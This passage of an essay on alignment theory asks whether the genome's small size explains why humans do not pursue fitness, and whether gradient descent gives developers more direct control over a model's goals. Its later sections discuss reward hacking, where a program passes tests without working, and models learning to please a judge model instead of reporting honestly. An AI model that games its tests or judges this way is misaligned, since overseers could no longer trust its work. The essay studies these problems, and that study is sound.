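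To make people seek fitness, evolution would have had to either attach rewards to a concept of fitness that they learned or have them inherit the concept complete. Pope's argument addresses the first route and Yudkowsky's the second. Turner's argument adds that even if early humans had formed the concept, their genes could not have encoded in advance which neurons would hold it. An unlimited genome would solve only the problem of storing a complete concept.

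Some people expect selection to produce fitness-seekers eventually. Yudkowsky suggests that a billion more years of it might be enough. He gives a fictional example from *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, in which an intelligent species kept evolving until its members cared only about outreproducing one another. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that if selection continues, our descendants "will mainly value reproduction". He thinks the only way to prevent this is to stop evolution, which would take a strong government over the whole civilization. One commenter agreed about the long run but pointed out that the aim would not just be more descendants, since relatives also count towards fitness.

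No direct evidence supports these forecasts, but none of them requires a longer genome. If Yudkowsky or Hanson is right, a genome about as long as ours could produce people who want fitness, given enough time and a large enough gap between what people want now and what would increase their fitness.

### A genome with one instruction

The instruction "maximize fitness" has 16 characters, which take 128 bits at eight bits per character. A lack of space can hardly be what kept such a short instruction out of our genes. But an animal that inherited only these 128 bits could do nothing with them.

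Storing the phrase "inclusive genetic fitness" in the genome would not supply an understanding of it, and the phrase is short only for readers who know some biology. Yudkowsky notes that people have had the idea of natural selection for less than two centuries, and that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth. The concept is also subtle. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA but do not count as relatives, because relatedness measures how much two individuals share of the genetic variation within their own population. By that measure, a full sister has a relatedness of one half and a first cousin one eighth.

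The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who introduced inclusive fitness in 1964, gave a rule for when selection favours helping a relative:

*r* × *B* > *C*,

where *r* is the relatedness, *B* is the number of extra children the relative can expect as a result, and *C* is the number the helper can expect to lose. Suppose a girl has some food that would add 0.02 expected children to whoever eats it, and giving it away would cost her 0.008. She should give it to her sister, since half of 0.02 is 0.01, but not to her cousin, since an eighth of 0.02 is only 0.0025. She has no way to observe any of these quantities, and a wish to maximize fitness would not supply them.

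She would also need to know which behaviours lead to reproduction. Biologists did not understand reciprocal altruism (helping others who will return the favour) or costly signalling (displaying qualities in ways that are hard to fake) until the twentieth century. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who tried to maximize fitness without such knowledge would fail badly. Even with that knowledge, fitness would be a poor signal to learn from, as it was for the simulated animals of Singh and colleagues.

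A defender of premise 5 can reply that these missing parts are what would make the description long, because the full specification would include everything a brain needs to understand fitness and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues had something like this in mind when they argued that an innate model of fitness would not fit through the information funnel. This is the best argument that genome size explains why people do not pursue fitness. But the written knowledge itself would take little space. A 300-page handbook on how to leave descendants, with 600,000 characters, would take 4.8 million bits, less than a thousandth of what the genome can hold. The circuits needed to understand the handbook might take far more, and nobody knows how much.

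People now build those circuits by learning, so the circuits do not have to be inherited. A student can understand inclusive fitness after a few lectures, but understanding it does not make students, or even evolutionary biologists, want it. They have the concept but lack a connection between it and reward. That connection would be hard to encode in a genome of any size, for the reasons Turner and Pope give.

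### Animals with room to spare

If a small genome explained why people do not pursue fitness, animals whose genomes could list all their neural connections should rely less on proxies for fitness. The genome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* could hold such a list more than two thousand times over. Yet the worm finds the bacteria it eats by following smells and tastes, and it will crawl towards an attractive smell that a researcher has put on a dish with no food.

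Insects fall between worms and people. Suppose an insect has a million neurons, about as many as a honeybee, with a thousand connections each. Naming one neuron in a million takes 20 bits, so listing all billion connections would take 20 billion bits. A genome a tenth as long as ours can hold 600 million bits, so the list would be about 33 times too long, compared with 600,000 times for people.

In the best-known case of an insect misled by a proxy, male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes how the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz discovered this, which they reported in a 1983 paper. They put four of the bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the biologists removed it, even though ants were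 biting one of them on the genitals.

The bottles were dry, so beer could not have attracted the males. Female jewel beetles are larger than males, golden brown, and covered with small dimples. The bottles were also large and golden brown, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light in a similar way. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted no beetles. The males evidently responded to the combination of size, colour and texture, which indicated a female as long as nothing else around them had it.

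In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Gwynne and Rentz discussed why males make such mistakes. Sperm takes little energy to produce, so an occasional mating error does a male little harm. A female puts much more into reproduction, and Gwynne had never heard of one making the same mistake. Suppose a male checked for one more sign of a female, and as a result rejected one real female in a hundred. Before there were bottles, he would have lost matings with no benefit in return. Once there were bottles, the extra check would have had a benefit, because trying to mate with one could be deadly. Rentz recalled that predatory ants dragged beetles off the bottles, and that the ground around the more attractive ones was littered with remains.

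The beetle supports both the explanation from changed environments and the explanation that selection does not distinguish between motives that produce the same behavior. Without bottles, a male that wanted large, brown, dimpled objects would have courted the same females as a male that wanted offspring. Bottles revealed a difference between these motives that already existed. The changed environment therefore explains why the male's motive now leads him away from fitness, but not why he had that motive instead of a desire for offspring.

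KUNC gives other examples of such evolutionary traps. After laying their eggs on a beach, sea turtles follow the moonlight over the water back to the sea, and hotel lights can lead them the wrong way. Hummingbirds mistook the red insulators on electric fences for flowers and died if they touched the wire.

These animals are a weak test in one respect, because a worm with 302 neurons could not reason about fitness however long its genome was. Its dependence on smells may come more from its small brain than from its genome. No known animal has both a brain that can form the concept of fitness and a genome long enough to list that brain's connections. The worm and the beetle show that animals follow proxies even without a severe shortage of genome, but the shortage may still have influenced people.

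### Sugar and contraception

Pope explains step by step why people like ice cream, and the explanation works equally well for sugar. People inherit a reward for sugar, fat and salt, which ice cream triggers strongly. Eating it makes them more inclined to eat it again, and companies can make money by selling whatever produces the strongest preference. In this account, a modern child starts with the same reward signals as an ancestral child but learns from different food, rather than inheriting a love of gazelle meat that is misdirected at supermarket food.

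Each of the rival explanations accounts for part of this. The tongue detects sugar at once, so genes could attach a reward to it without finding a learned concept. The reward also comes soon enough to learn from. Cheap refined sugar is new, which explains the harm. While sugar was scarce, people who loved it and people who wanted only to be well nourished would both have eaten nearly all they could find, so selection would have barely favored one group over the other.

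Genome size explains very little of why people do not pursue fitness. An exception such as "stop wanting sweet things once you have more than enough of them every day" would take up little of the genome. People already have some control of this kind, since a full stomach reduces appetite. A much larger genome would still have no exception for supermarkets, because selection can favour an exception only after animals have met the situation it covers.

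Contraception is a harder case. A male beetle apparently cannot tell a bottle from a female, but a couple using a condom know that it prevents pregnancy and use it for that reason, so better information would not change what they do. Selection gave people a desire for sex and strong feelings for the children they have. Before reliable contraception, these two motives together produced children whether or not anyone had planned them, so a separate desire to conceive would have added little.

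How new this situation is depends on how well older methods of contraception worked. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay arguing that human evolution largely succeeded by its own standard, claims that people used something like condoms at least 5,000 years ago and that many premodern peoples knew herbal methods. If these methods had been common and effective, selection would have had a few hundred generations to favour a stronger desire for children. Not everyone has such a desire, which suggests that the methods were unreliable or rare, that customs discouraged them, or that people differed too little in the relevant genes.

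Reliable contraception should make such differences matter much more. Suppose one person in a hundred inherits a tendency to want children that leads to 10 percent more of them, and that each carrier passes it on intact. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then rises by a factor of 1.1 in each generation, and half the population will carry the tendency after

ln(99)/ln(1.1) ≈ 48

generations, or about 1,200 years. With an advantage of only 0.1 percent, the same change takes about 4,600 generations. Modern contraception has existed for only two or three, so its widespread use is not evidence that selection cannot respond to it.

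In comments on the same essay, one person expected groups with high fertility to replace those with low fertility, until people either loved having children more or cared less about sex. Another replied that attitudes to family size now spread between groups faster than genes can change, so today's differences in fertility reflect culture more than inheritance. That is a good reason to doubt the prediction from the simple calculation above. But both arguments concern how fast selection could act, and neither depends on the length of the genome.

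### How far people fall short

The explanations above assume that people fall well short of pursuing fitness, which *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes. It notes that humans are more than ten thousand times as numerous as a typical species of great ape, and argues that a process aiming at many copies of human genes has therefore succeeded spectacularly. On this view, it does not matter that people eat because they are hungry and have sex because they enjoy it. The essay adds that some people do seem to seek descendants deliberately, citing the ancient command to "be fruitful and multiply" and how much old noble families cared about bloodlines.

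The main objection is that selection increases a gene's share relative to the alternatives in the same population, and that share can rise while the total number of copies falls. One commenter imagined a gene A that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more but, with every copy, makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Suppose that people without A have 2.00 children at first and carriers have 2.02. As A spreads, both numbers fall, but carriers always have more children than non-carriers, so in the end everyone has A, even if the species is then dying out. Gene B disappears, although it would have made the species more numerous. The size of the human population is therefore weak evidence of whether people's motives match what selection favours.

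The essay's defence is that selection also acts between groups and species, so a gene such as A can lose in the long run when its carriers' whole population shrinks. Such selection occurs, but the commenter's reply is more convincing, because most selection acts on differences within populations. Many people know they could raise their genes' share by having more children, and choose not to.

The AI researcher Nate Soares proposes a sharper test in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Someone offers to kill you now and replace you with something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A person who wanted only fitness would accept, but most people find the offer abhorrent. This shows that fitness is not people's overriding aim, but not that they care nothing for it. A parent who loves three children and hopes for grandchildren has motives that come close to fitness,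 and would refuse the offer as firmly as anyone else.

The success of human populations bears on whether the small genome explains why people do not pursue fitness. If ordinary desires served reproduction well for most of human history, a fitness-seeker would rarely have done much better. It then becomes more plausible that people lack this goal because selection barely favored it, and there is less need to explain its absence by a shortage of space in the genome.

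### What is left for genome size to explain

Premise 5 is probably wrong about why people do not pursue fitness. An unlimited genome would not have given evolution a path to fitness-seekers or given fitness-seekers an advantage, and animals with spare genome capacity also follow proxies for fitness. Pope accepts that the genome is an information bottleneck but thinks it matters more that selection adjusts the settings of a learning process and has very little direct influence on what an individual learns. That would still be true if the settings took up a thousand times more DNA, unless selection also used the extra DNA to encode what people now learn.

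Genome size more plausibly explains what people pursue instead of fitness than why they don't pursue fitness. A short genome favours a few general rewards, such as one for sweetness, over a long list of particular things to want. But the grounding problem and sparse feedback also predict a reward for sweetness, so that reward isn't evidence for one explanation over the others.

Sibling recognition is more informative. If Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides are right, the mechanism combines two cues, gives one priority over the other, and adjusts both generosity and sexual interest. An inherited mechanism of that kind needs much more detail than a taste for sugar, and the genome evidently had room for it. But the mechanism doesn't refer to shared genes, which are the reason it is useful and which no child can detect. We would expect this if the motives genes can supply depend more on what people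 can detect than on how much genetic information a motive requires.

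## What limits the information that gradient descent puts into a network

According to Premise 6, gradient descent escapes the limit on what genes can specify because it changes a network's weights directly. Selection can change brains only by changing the genomes that grow them. The premise therefore depends on how much information can reach the weights, and by what route.

Each step of gradient descent applies the same rule to every weight:

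new weight = old weight − *η* × slope.

The slope is the rate at which the network's error rises as that weight increases, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. If *η* is 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a slope of 0.2 becomes 0.48. A network with a trillion weights has a trillion slopes, and one backward pass calculates them all. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so changes accumulate unless later steps overwrite them.

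Animals pass on far less, because when they die they lose most of what they learned in the inner loop, during their lifetimes. Zador contrasts this with *transfer learning*, in which engineers start a new task from an already trained network. For example, they can copy all the weights of a network that tells elephants from giraffes into one that will learn to tell trees from cars. The animal equivalent would be a girl born with a copy of her grandmother's brain, including everything her grandmother had learned.

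The gradient depends only on the current weights and a batch of examples, so an update that changes a trillion weights can add no more information than the batch contains. If the batch consists of one yes-or-no answer that the network thought equally likely either way, every weight may shift, but the answer supplies only one bit. A network can therefore lack information because it has no room for it or because training never supplied it, just as a genome can.

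### Which part of training resembles evolution

Zador, who called training "supervised evolution", compares it to evolution and lifetime learning combined. In this comparison, neither process passes information to the other, so there can be no bottleneck between them.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares evolution only with *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra can run after its mother minutes after birth, so evolution must have built in a great deal. Pretraining is a practical way to give a network a similar head start, on which reinforcement learning can build. He describes the resulting models as "ghosts" instead of animals because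 they come from imitating what people have written. In a post that MarketNews reproduced, he adds that billions of weights need an information-dense supervision signal, which internet documents supply.

Patel objected that whatever evolution passes on has to fit in three gigabytes of DNA, whereas a model's weights already are the brain. (His figure counts a byte for each letter of DNA, four times what a letter can hold.) He thinks evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA involves dramatic compression and that inherited learning algorithms take over after birth. But he thinks pretraining both stores knowledge and builds circuits for general skills such as *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from the text in front of it without any change to its weights.

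In Karpathy's mapping, a bottleneck would come at the end of pretraining, but the network passes all its weights to the next stage. He would like researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". That would in effect add a bottleneck, and what passed through it would be closer to what Patel thinks genes supply.

Byrnes places the bottleneck earlier, at the training code, which is much too short to list the weights that training will produce. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to this code, evolution to the engineers, a lifetime's learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained network.

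Byrnes thinks engineers can write this code by hand because learning algorithms rely on a few general principles. A program that recognizes trucks, by contrast, has to capture all the shapes and colours trucks come in, so learning is the best way to produce it. His mapping suits systems that keep learning as they work, as people do, but it fits less well when gradient descent itself produces a way of learning, as in Karpathy's example of in-context learning. Byrnes concedes that the language model GPT-3 "sorta" learns in its earlier layers and uses the result in later ones, but he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for human-level intelligence.

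| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of learning in one lifetime | What passes from one to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zador | The whole of training | The whole of training | No separate handover |
| Karpathy | Pretraining on text | Later training | All the weights |
| Byrnes | Engineers' work on the code | The whole of training | The code |

Premise 6 assumes that evolution corresponds to training. Byrnes instead compares a trained network to an adult brain, which is also far larger than the specification that set up its learning. On this mapping, training does not escape the bottleneck. Each mapping captures a real similarity, so neither is simply correct. It is more useful to measure the possible bottlenecks one at a time.

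### How much a trillion weights can hold

According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), today's leading language models have more than a trillion weights. At 16 bits each, a common format, a trillion weights take up 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. That is about 2,700 times the six billion bits that a human genome can hold.

The storage size of a network's weights overstates how much the network can remember, because many different settings of the weights produce almost the same behaviour. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity directly by training small language models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Choosing one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model can predict a random sequence better than chance only by remembering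 it, because no general rule helps.

A model that gives a sequence the probability *p* can describe it in −log₂ *p* bits. If a trained model can describe one of its 704-bit training sequences in only 100 bits, it has memorized the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up the memorized bits over all the sequences and repeated the experiment with more and more data. The models memorized small collections completely. With larger ones, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with a million weights could hold about 5,100 sequences. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored no training data.

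Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found about two bits per weight for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 bits per weight for randomly assigned labels, or 0.83 if the fitted line must pass through zero. The table applies these figures to a network with a trillion weights.

| Measure | Bits per weight | Total for a trillion weights | Multiple of the human genome |
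|---|---|---|---|
| Storage at 16 bits | 16 | 16 trillion | 2,700 |
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion | 600 |
| Invented facts | 2 | 2 trillion | 330 |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 780 billion | 130 |

This is a long extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues' models for the random sequences had at most 20 million weights, and a trillion is 50,000 times as many. Their figure is also a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. Many very large models divide their weights among "experts", only a few of which process any one token, but this seems to reduce capacity only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that using 32 experts reduced a model's capacity by a factor of only 1.3, although the model used just 8.8 percent of its weights at a time. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing two to four bits per weight.

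Even by the lowest figure, the network can store more than a hundred times as much information as the genome, so premise 6 is right about storage. But it matters more that the network doesn't have to be built from a much shorter description. Its weights and the small program that runs them are the whole network, while a genome has to specify a brain whose list of connections would be 600,000 times too long to fit in it.

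### The code and the reward specification

The code that sets up training has to produce something far larger than itself. If it has 10,000 lines of 50 characters, at eight bits per character, it takes up four million bits. That is a four-millionth of the space that a trillion weights occupy. It is also less than a thousandth of the genome's capacity, so by this measure the code is a tighter bottleneck than the genome.

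Some code does the same job as inherited wiring rules. Zador gives the example of convolutional networks, an image-recognition design partly inspired by studies of the visual cortex. They apply the same small patch of weights at every position in an image, because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A layer that connects every pixel of a 28-by-28 image to each of 784 outputs has 614,656 weights, while a layer that slides a single three-by-three patch across the image has nine. A line or two of code thus builds in a structure that training would otherwise have to learn from examples.

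A reward's specification can be just as short. For mathematics problems, it might only check whether the network's answer matches the stored one. Byrnes expects engineers to start with whatever reward is easy and obvious and then proceed by trial and error.

The code is like the genome in that it is short, comes before learning and cannot list what learning will produce. But it can draw much more freely on things outside itself. One line can direct training to trillions of words, or to a second network with billions of weights that scores the first one's output, and neither counts towards the length of the code. A genome also relies on things it does not contain, such as the food a grandmother cooks, but it has to work in whatever surroundings the child is born into, while engineers choose what a network will encounter.

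The genome's instructions for building a brain and an engineer's training code are also short for different reasons. Selection has to add each useful bit to the genome and then preserve it against mutation. Engineers write short code because it works, and they can lengthen it if it stops working. They can also inspect a partly trained network and change the reward the same day.

### One bit per attempt

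After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model at tasks such as solving equations or fixing software. The model writes a long attempt, and a checker marks it pass or fail. The common *policy gradient* methods then make the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

For one attempt, the change to the weights is roughly

change = direction × score,

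where the direction is whichever adjustment of the weights would make that attempt more likely, and the score says how well it did compared with other attempts at the same problem. The direction comes from the model and its own attempt, so it contains nothing new about what the checker rewards. Thinking Machines infers that only the score can supply that information. Training may adjust every weight in the network, but a simple pass or fail supplies at most one bit for the purpose.

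Often it supplies much less. If a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, the average information in the result is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *bits per sample*, compares this with pretraining, where the model finds out what the right token was. The answer is then worth −log₂ *p* bits, which is large when the model thought it unlikely.

| Chance of being right | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass or fail |
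|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A model gets more information from a pass or fail than from being shown the right answer only when it usually succeeds. This is one reason reinforcement learning works best on a model that pretraining has already made fairly capable.

The attempts are also long. Models that reason at length may write more than 10,000 tokens before they get one result. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord guesses that tasks taking a person an hour or two need about a million tokens. Reinforcement learning on such tasks then offers less than a millionth of a bit per token, whereas Ord estimates that pretraining offers about three bits per token for most of its length.

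Ord checked his pretraining figure against GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion weights and to have trained on about ten trillion tokens. At about 30 bits per weight, that gives three bits of storage per token, which matches the three bits available from each token in pretraining. The match is weaker than it looks, because by Morris and colleagues' estimate a trillion weights can memorize only about 0.36 bits per token. The gap between the two kinds of training still holds, since it is far larger than any uncertainty about storage. Ord stresses that his figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less than the signal contains.

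The totals are small compared with a genome. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, made about 5.3 million attempts, so it received at most 5.3 million bits from their results. That is slightly less than a thousandth of what the human genome can hold.

If reinforcement learning adds so little information, a very small change to a network should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with *LoRA*, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a table of weights *W* with

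*W* + *γBA*,

where *B* and *A* are much thinner tables and *γ* is a fixed scale. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, the smallest size, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, so together they have 8,192.

For a model with eight billion weights, a rank-1 addition has about three million. On the mathematics problems, training only the addition worked as well as training all eight billion weights, provided that each method used a suitable step size. Small additions did worse than full training when the model learned from large collections of written examples, which contain far more information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports lower bounds of up to two bits per trained weight, so three million weights might hold about six million bits, far more than 320,000 bits.

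The abstract of *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* reports 91 percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from a model of about eight billion weights after training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. But the model was from the Qwen2.5 family. Thinking Machines avoided these models in its main experiments because their pretraining included data that improved their mathematics. The 13 numbers may therefore have mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

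A large change in a network's behavior may take little information if the network already shows the new habit occasionally. By Kimura's formula for selection, making a habit that appears in one attempt in 1,024 appear in every attempt takes only ten bits.

The pass-or-fail signal is more like the rate at which selection adds information than like the genome. The signal limits how fast information about success arrives, while the genome limits how much can pass from one generation to the next. In an example from Hledík and colleagues, selection could add at most 600 bits per generation in a population of 10,000, or 0.06 bits per individual. Births and passes are both scarce results that come after a long series of actions, with little to show which actions mattered.

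Developers can also widen this channel without changing the network's size. They can give marks for partial success, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. They can reward sound reasoning in a failed attempt, but Patel notes that DeepSeek's researchers had difficulty making such signals work. Thinking Machines cautions that its figure of one bit may apply only to policy gradient methods. A system that learned to predict what it would observe, as well as whether it would succeed, could gain much more from each attempt. People seem to learn this way, as when an entrepreneur whose company fails learns much more than the fact that it failed.

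Bits also differ in value. Most of the information in a hastily written internet comment is useless, whereas the signal that an attempt at a difficult task passed is directly relevant to doing that task. Comparing total bits therefore understates how much reinforcement learning can change.

### A preference for simple functions

Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and they may disagree about everything else. Zador illustrates the problem with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The natural next number is 10, but the formula

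2*n* + (4/3)(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

gives the same first four numbers and then 42. A straight line needs two adjustable numbers and a formula of this kind needs five. A learner that prefers shorter descriptions will predict 10, and a genome short of space might force the same choice on a brain.

Lack of space can also force a network to learn a rule instead of memorizing answers. Suppose a network has to add any two whole numbers below 1,000. There are a million pairs, and each answer takes 11 bits, so memorizing them all takes 11 million bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with a million weights can't hold them all, and it will do well only if it finds a rule for addition. A network with ten million weights has room to memorize every answer.

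When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized particular passages until their capacity was full. Their predictions of new text got worse as the amount of training data approached that capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded it. The researchers favour the explanation that a model with no room left to store separate passages has to learn what they have in common.

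Today's largest models are well past this point. Thinking Machines estimates that language datasets contain around one bit of unpredictable information per token. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens would contain 20 trillion bits, more than five times what a trillion weights could memorize at 3.6 bits each. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, has only 0.07 bits of storage per token. Karpathy calls what survives a "hazy recollection" of the text. The weights are therefore a bottleneck between the training data and the network, whereas the genome is a bottleneck between everything that selection has gathered and the brain.

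Limited capacity cannot explain why training favors simple functions in a network that has more capacity than it needs. Part of the reason is probably that gradient descent adds up the gradients from its examples. Learning a pattern that all the examples share lowers the error on every one, so each step pushes the weights towards it, whereas memorizing one example lowers the error only on that example. Some runs in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* fit this explanation. Training cut the number of bits needed to describe random sequences that the model had never seen from 1,068 to about 840, before the model had memorized any training sequence by the paper's measure. The model was learning that all tokens were about equally likely, the only general fact about such data.

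In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, whether a network memorizes or generalizes depends on which it does faster. If so, whether it learns the simpler solution depends on the size of the network, the amount of data and the length of training. The preference for simple solutions is a tendency that repetition can overcome. A ten-digit telephone number has no pattern to exploit, but a network trained on it often enough can store its 33 bits.

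This preference is therefore only a partial analogue of the genome. Both favour general rules over lists of exceptions, which is why Zador compares the genome's small size to the constraints engineers use against overfitting. But a genome cannot specify an arbitrary wiring diagram for a large brain, however useful it would be, while enough data can push a network towards almost any function its weights can express. Engineers who want a limit as strict as the genome's have to build one, as Shuvaev and colleagues did when they made a much smaller network generate all of a large network's weights.

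## Can developers train for a goal more directly than genes can?

A trillion weights have room for a very detailed goal. According to Premise 6, whatever a network comes to pursue should also match its *training signal* more closely than people's desires match fitness, because gradient descent changes the weights directly. The training signal is whatever produces the numbers used to adjust the weights, such as a checker's pass or fail.

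Developers want something beyond that signal. A company that rewards a model for passing software tests wants working software, and uses the tests only to measure that. Training can therefore go wrong because the signal rewards the wrong thing, or because the model learns to pursue something other than what the signal rewards. Only the second problem can occur in evolution, because natural selection has no intentions that a signal could misrepresent.

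*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay against using evolution to predict how AI training will turn out, points out that selection acts on genes as units of heredity, not on molecules of DNA. If it acted on the molecules, we would expect animals to fill their cells with spare copies of their genomes, which would take almost no resources. Spare copies do not produce more descendants, so an animal gains nothing by making them. Training, by contrast, does reward a program that passes its tests without working, because the training signal contains only the test result.

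### The case that developers have more control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in their 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that developers can shape an AI more directly than genes and parents can shape a child. They observe that parents can only influence a child's brain from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, and must rely on the child's evolved drives to do the rest. Developers can read every weight in a network and calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they want, so Belrose and Pope write that with AIs, "we are the innate reward system."

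In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes disputes the essay and says he is not sure what that sentence means, even for language models. Belrose replied in a comment there that people update the network's circuitry directly, using an optimizer with access to all of it.

Pope points out in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that developers can also penalize an unwanted behaviour once they see it, whereas selection could not act against a desire for ice cream before ice cream existed. Developers can restore a model to its exact earlier state and try a different correction, which nobody can do with a child. Byrnes objects that this works less well for a system that keeps learning while people use it, because the system will have changed somewhat since developers tested it. Belrose answers that developers can let the system learn during the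 experiments and observe the results.

Finally, developers can reward things that no sense organ detects. Byrnes notes that a reward trained on people's judgments does not reproduce their innate drives. The drive behind laughter probably involves hormone levels and poorly understood signals in the hypothalamus, while an adult's sense of humour also reflects a lifetime of learning, and the trained reward copies the adult's sense of humour. The trained reward has room for this learning. A network with eight billion weights that judges another network's jokes takes up 128 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, which is more than 20 times what the human genome can hold and 64,000 times the two million bits that Byrnes's guess implies for our inherited reward circuitry.

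The lack of a storage limit may not explain all of these advantages. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will fail to instil the goals developers want, just as selection for fitness failed to stop people using condoms. The reply proposes that training a model for a particular task resembles breeding animals more than it resembles natural selection. A sheepdog breeder watches how the dogs herd and chooses the parents accordingly. Others who prefer this comparison think that people bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour, and that the method might break down only for minds far more capable than ours.

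Breeders, like developers, select deliberately, but whatever they achieve still has to pass through a genome. Comparing the two therefore helps separate the effects of deliberate choice from those of direct access to the weights.

| What a developer can do | Can a breeder do it? |
|---|---|
| Choose which behaviour to reward | Yes |
| Reward anything an adult can recognize | Yes, since the breeder is the judge |
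| Change the reward after a mistake | Yes, but only from one generation to the next |
| Describe the aim in words the learner understands | No |
| Adjust every connection separately | No |
| Pass on everything a trained individual has learned | No |

The genomic bottleneck rules out the last two, but it isn't why a breeder can't describe the aim. Even a puppy with an unlimited genome would need to learn language before it could understand an instruction.

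### From a written principle to new weights

Suppose developers want a programming model to follow the principle "Tell the user about any test that still fails." One common way of turning that sentence into changes in the weights works like this:

1. Pretraining has already given the model some grasp of users, tests and failure, because it had to predict text about them.
2. The model receives a programming request and writes four different replies.
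3. A judge, which is usually another language model, reads the principle beside each reply and gives it a score. Say the scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3.
4. The training program subtracts the average, 0.5, which leaves +0.4, 0, −0.2 and −0.2.
5. A policy gradient update uses these numbers to make the first reply more likely and the last two less likely.
6. The cycle repeats with many thousands of other requests.

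The result is imprecise for any single reply because all of its tokens share one score. If the best reply above has 2,000 tokens and only 20 of them report the failing test, all 2,000 become more likely. Over many requests, habits that appear equally often in good and bad replies cancel out, and the habit of reporting failures remains. Sutskever says in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that a *value function*, which estimates partway through whether things are going well, could speed this up. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

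In these steps, the principle's words affect the model being trained only through the judge's scores, one number for each reply. Genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent "sister". Developers avoid this problem because the backward pass finds the weights that contributed to a reply, wherever they are. But those weights may not represent what the developers had in mind. If the model's concept of honest reporting and its concept of what judges like both helped produce the reply, the update strengthens both. Developers therefore still face a milder form of the grounding problem, because they can specify a concept to the judge but not which of the model's own concepts the score should attach to.

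Like the midbrain detector that teaches a gosling to follow its mother, the judge trains another system from outside, though the judge is far more sophisticated. When developers train the judge on human preferences and then use it to train the model, they recreate the two-level arrangement that some blame for the gap between human motives and fitness, even though they have no shortage of storage. However, they can keep correcting the judge while the model is still learning from it.

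Developers can also include the principle in the model's prompt. Byrnes observes, in Belrose and Pope's favour, that a language model fresh from pretraining outputs what it predicts will come next, without a separate goal of imitating. If the prompt leads it to predict an honest engineer's reply, it writes one, so for such a model, understanding the principle comes close to following it.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system can predict and imitate friendly creatures without becoming friendly, just as nobody has to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Pope expects human values to be easy for a network to learn and to connect with its decisions, so that AI would be aligned before it could destroy civilization. A critic made the same objection to Pope, saying that his examples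 showed networks evaluating moral questions, which is different from caring about the answers.

Who is right hardly matters for a model that only predicts text, because its friendly output is friendly either way. The question becomes serious once scores instead of human writing determine which outputs become more likely, because a reply can then earn a high score even if no honest person would have written it.

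### Several motives behind one score

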